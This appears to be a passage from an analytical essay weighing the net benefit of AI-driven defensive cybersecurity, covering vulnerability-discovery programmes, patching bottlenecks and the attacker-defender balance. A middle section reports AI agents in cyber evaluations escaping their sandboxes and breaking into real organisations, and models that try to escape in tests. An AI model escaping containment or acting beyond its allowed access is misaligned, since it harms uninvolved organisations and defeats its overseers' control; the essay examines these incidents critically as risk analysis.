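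The argument about cost has already weakened, since a newer model succeeded in 7 of 10 attempts. If each attempt cost the same, each success would cost less than half as much. The exploit_agent server and the PaperCut campaign are also the kind of evidence he found missing. But his advice doesn't depend on how much attackers use AI. He wants companies to limit which accounts have powerful access and to change stolen passwords at once, so that one break-in doesn't give attackers the whole network. These measures work even when attackers exploit an unreported flaw.

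VulnCheck traced the discovery of 442 catalogued flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two, so it doubts that the discoveries were very useful to attackers. It may be right, but the count would also be low if maintainers had repaired the dangerous flaws before attackers found them, as the project intended.

In ITPro's *Vulnerability disclosures are rocketing, but AI is changing the types of flaw* (2026), Steve Povolny of the security company Exabeam gives two possible explanations for why zero-day attacks have risen so little: AI isn't yet good at finding important new flaws, or governments and brokers are finding them and keeping them secret. He thinks the second explanation is less likely. The results from Firefox and Cloudflare count against the first, at least for the best models.

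Some practitioners expect attackers to benefit first and defenders later, as in the model. *Daniel Miessler on the AI Attack/Defense Balance* (Schneier, 2025) endorses Miessler's forecast that attackers will have the advantage for three to five years, and for longer against less advanced defenders. Miessler expects defenders to win after that because they can give an AI system full knowledge of their own company, while an outsider has to guess. Counting from October 2025, the change would come between 2028 and 2030.

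### Safety tests that broke into real organisations

Developers also run cyber evaluations to test how well their models can attack. They give an AI agent a hacking task inside a sandbox, a closed environment meant to keep it away from real systems. In July 2026, OpenAI agents in one of these evaluations broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured evaluations. Meta and Google also disclosed cases.

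The victims had not agreed to take part. Developers ran the tests to make AI safer, so the harm to these organisations counts against defensive work. The four terms in the sum for net benefit don't cover this harm, because no outside attacker used the tests, no rival reacted, and nobody dropped another protection. The sum should include a fifth term for accidents, which would also cover a virus escaping from a vaccine laboratory.

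The developers argue that they should continue because they can't decide how to release a model without knowing what it can do. Anthropic says it created Project Glasswing because of abilities it had observed in Mythos Preview. If it hadn't tested for them, it might have released the model to everyone and learned about them from the first victims. This is a good reason to run evaluations, but it doesn't justify running them where a mistake would give the agent internet access.

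Small risks add up over many tests. If a company runs 1,000 tests and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an escape, there is a 63% chance of at least one escape. Cutting the risk of each test to 1 in 100,000 lowers that to 1%. A more capable agent will find more ways out of the same sandbox, so a setup that was safe last year may not be safe now.

In August OpenAI announced that it had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. Anthropic halted cyber evaluations by outside testers and suspended its riskier training environments for several weeks. In November it released Mythos 5.2, which it says finds flaws better than its predecessor and tries to escape less often in controlled tests (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*). These results are encouraging, but they come from Anthropic's own tests, and the sandbox still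 has to contain a model that does try to escape.

### Which version of the claim survives?

The claim that every defensive project is better than not doing it looks false in cybersecurity. A scan that sends volunteers mostly false alarms can burden them more than it helps, and an evaluation that breaks into a company may do more harm than its findings justify. The second case is less clear because developers may have learned a great deal from the tests, though they could have learned most of it from a properly isolated test.

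The presumption that defensive work is good on average is strong for developers who search their own code for vulnerabilities before releasing it, and for people who write and install patches, but it is weak for searching other people's code when nobody has time to fix the vulnerabilities found. DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge was therefore wise to reward patches as well as the discovery of vulnerabilities.

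The portfolio reading holds up best, provided the portfolio includes enough repair. Mozilla's 271 repairs and the 2,100 by Anthropic's customers do protect software, and Anthropic and OpenAI both now say repair is the bottleneck. Still, attackers exploited more flaws in 2026 than in 2025, and nobody knows how many they would have exploited without these programmes. Researchers could better estimate that number by comparing successful attacks on software the programmes covered with those on similar software they didn't cover.

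Whether Glasswing was a good idea also depends on what it is compared with. Once Mythos Preview existed, giving it to defenders first was probably better than releasing it to everyone or leaving it unused. The case for the project is weaker if the alternative was never building the model, because the project protects people partly from a danger that Anthropic helped bring about sooner. Anthropic can reply that rivals would soon have built similar models anyway. OpenAI's progress by August supports that, unless OpenAI moved faster because Anthropic had shown what was possible.
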